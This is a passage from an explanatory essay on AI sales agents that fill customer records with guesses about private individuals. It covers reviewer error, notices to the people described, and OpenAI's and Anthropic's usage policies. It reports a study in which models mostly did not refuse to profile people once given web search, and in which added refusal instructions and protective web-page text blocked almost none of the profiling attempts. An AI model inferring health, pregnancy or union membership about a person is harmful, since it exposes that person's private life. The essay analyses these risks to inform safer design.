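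Reviewers also accept weak evidence. Khan and colleagues showed two reviewers 100 sets of posts, each with the guess it was supposed to support. The reviewers didn't know whether the system had cited the posts or a program had picked them at random from the same person's history. They accepted the cited posts 85% of the time and the random ones 33% of the time, and they agreed with each other on only 72% of the sets. Both reviewers were members of the research team working on a small sample, and a salesperson with a quota would probably be less careful.

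The review screen could show evidence against the match. A note such as "About 200 women in the country have this name, and the page doesn't mention her employer" would make a reviewer hesitate more than a yellow dot would.

### A notice when the agent first writes

The software could also email people the first time an agent adds something to their record. The email could link to a page that shows Marsh the actual values, although European law requires only the categories. The company could also hold back new guesses for a week so that she can correct them first.

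The main drawback is the large number of notices described earlier, so a company might send one only when the agent has inferred something, not when it has copied a detail such as a job title.

The message should link to the values rather than include them, and the link should require her to confirm her email address, because a colleague might read the message. This wouldn't help the other Helen Marsh, because the page would still reveal her leave and the company can't reach her.

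### What the model does when told to complete a record

If the software gives a model Marsh's name and email address and tells it only to "complete this record", the instruction doesn't make clear whether the company wants guesses. The model should fill in what a source states, leave the other fields blank with a reason, and offer any harmless guess separately, marked as a guess. It can't ask a question for each of 10,000 leads, but the software could ask the customer once, when she creates the field, whether guesses are acceptable.

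OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, partly supports this approach. Under the spec, models should ask for clarification where appropriate and express uncertainty. It gives sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists "Protect people's privacy" among the spec's rules.

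But a model should normally follow the instructions of the developer whose software it runs in, and that software typically requires a precise format. If the format has room only for an age band, the model can't record any uncertainty about it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

A model could also refuse to research a private person at all. Chen and colleagues, who built the research agent IcebergExplorer, recorded how often various models declined to profile the 30 computer scientists in their main test:

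| Model | No web access | Web search | Search and reasoning | Research mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | not tested | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek (V3, or R1 for reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The models refused most often without web access, when they had almost no accurate information to give and could do the least harm. Some of these refusals may have reflected only that lack of information. With ordinary search, no model refused. Google's research mode, which carries out longer investigations, refused every time, so a developer can evidently build a product that declines such requests. That product would also have declined requests about these 30 people, who had all agreed to take part, because it could not tell that they had agreed.

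Chen and colleagues then tested whether an added instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks would stop their own agent, using four models at four stages of the agent's work. The instruction blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations. In the other, GPT-4o declined 6.88% of the requests. Protective text that people might add to their own web pages blocked at most 0.23% of attempts.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a vendor shouldn't rely on a prompt instruction to keep health guesses out of its customers' records. A check in the software that saves the value works even if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

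### Developers' rules on profiling

Model developers also restrict what their customers may do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to profile people's "private or sensitive information without their authorization" or to classify individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes".

The guess about Marsh's maternity leave seems to break both rules. The second rule mentions profiling in general, so read literally it might even cover a label such as "likely to buy". OpenAI presumably reads the rule more narrowly, since it publishes a customer story about Clay's enrichment agent.

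Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (dated 12 November 2026, according to the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas), customers may not "compile, aggregate, or enrich personal data from multiple sources" to build profiles for sale or disclosure to others without the knowledge and agreement of the people described. This applies only when the profile furthers another use that the policy prohibits, and ordinary sales work isn't on that list. The payroll company also keeps Marsh's profile for itself, though a vendor that supplies profiles to customers comes closer to what the rule describes.

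Anthropic's separate help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, is stricter. It prohibits using agents to create profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances", whether or not anyone sells the profiles. Marsh's "personal context" field closely fits the last category. A job title would probably be acceptable, which may be how Anthropic reconciles this rule with the enrichment products available inside Claude.

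Both companies require human review when their models are used for important decisions, such as those about jobs and credit. Anthropic says the reviewer must be qualified and have the authority to change the result, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. But these requirements don't cover internal research that isn't itself the recommendation. If a recruiter reads Marsh's record and decides for himself, the agent's entry probably counts as research, and nobody has to check it.

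The developers can suspend customers who break their rules, but violations are hard to spot. For example, a request to read a web page and return a conversation opener looks harmless unless the answer mentions a pregnancy. The policies are most useful to a vendor that wants to comply, because it can turn them into a list of forbidden fields.

### Whether strict rules would make agents useless

These precautions may be excessive for work details, such as who runs a payroll department. Suppose an agent looks up 1,000 job titles. It finds 600 on current pages, can infer another 300 with 70% accuracy, and has no basis for guessing the last 100. A ban on guessing would avoid 90 wrong titles but lose 210 right ones. If a wrong title does the company about as much harm as a right one does it good, the company is better off with the guesses, and they do very little harm to the people described.

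The threshold formula gives the same answer, since 70% is above the 50% needed when the stakes are equal. The company can let the agent guess job titles, provided they are labeled as estimates, and still forbid guesses about health. Most of what salespeople want from an agent is in the permitted group, so under well-designed rules they would lose mainly the personal remarks.

Some work details are sensitive. The job titles "parish priest" and "trade union organiser" also suggest a person's religion or union membership. If the person or her employer published the title on a current page, copying it is accurate, although European law may still restrict its use. An agent that infers "union organiser" from somebody's social media posts is guessing at a protected attribute, even though the field is called "job title".
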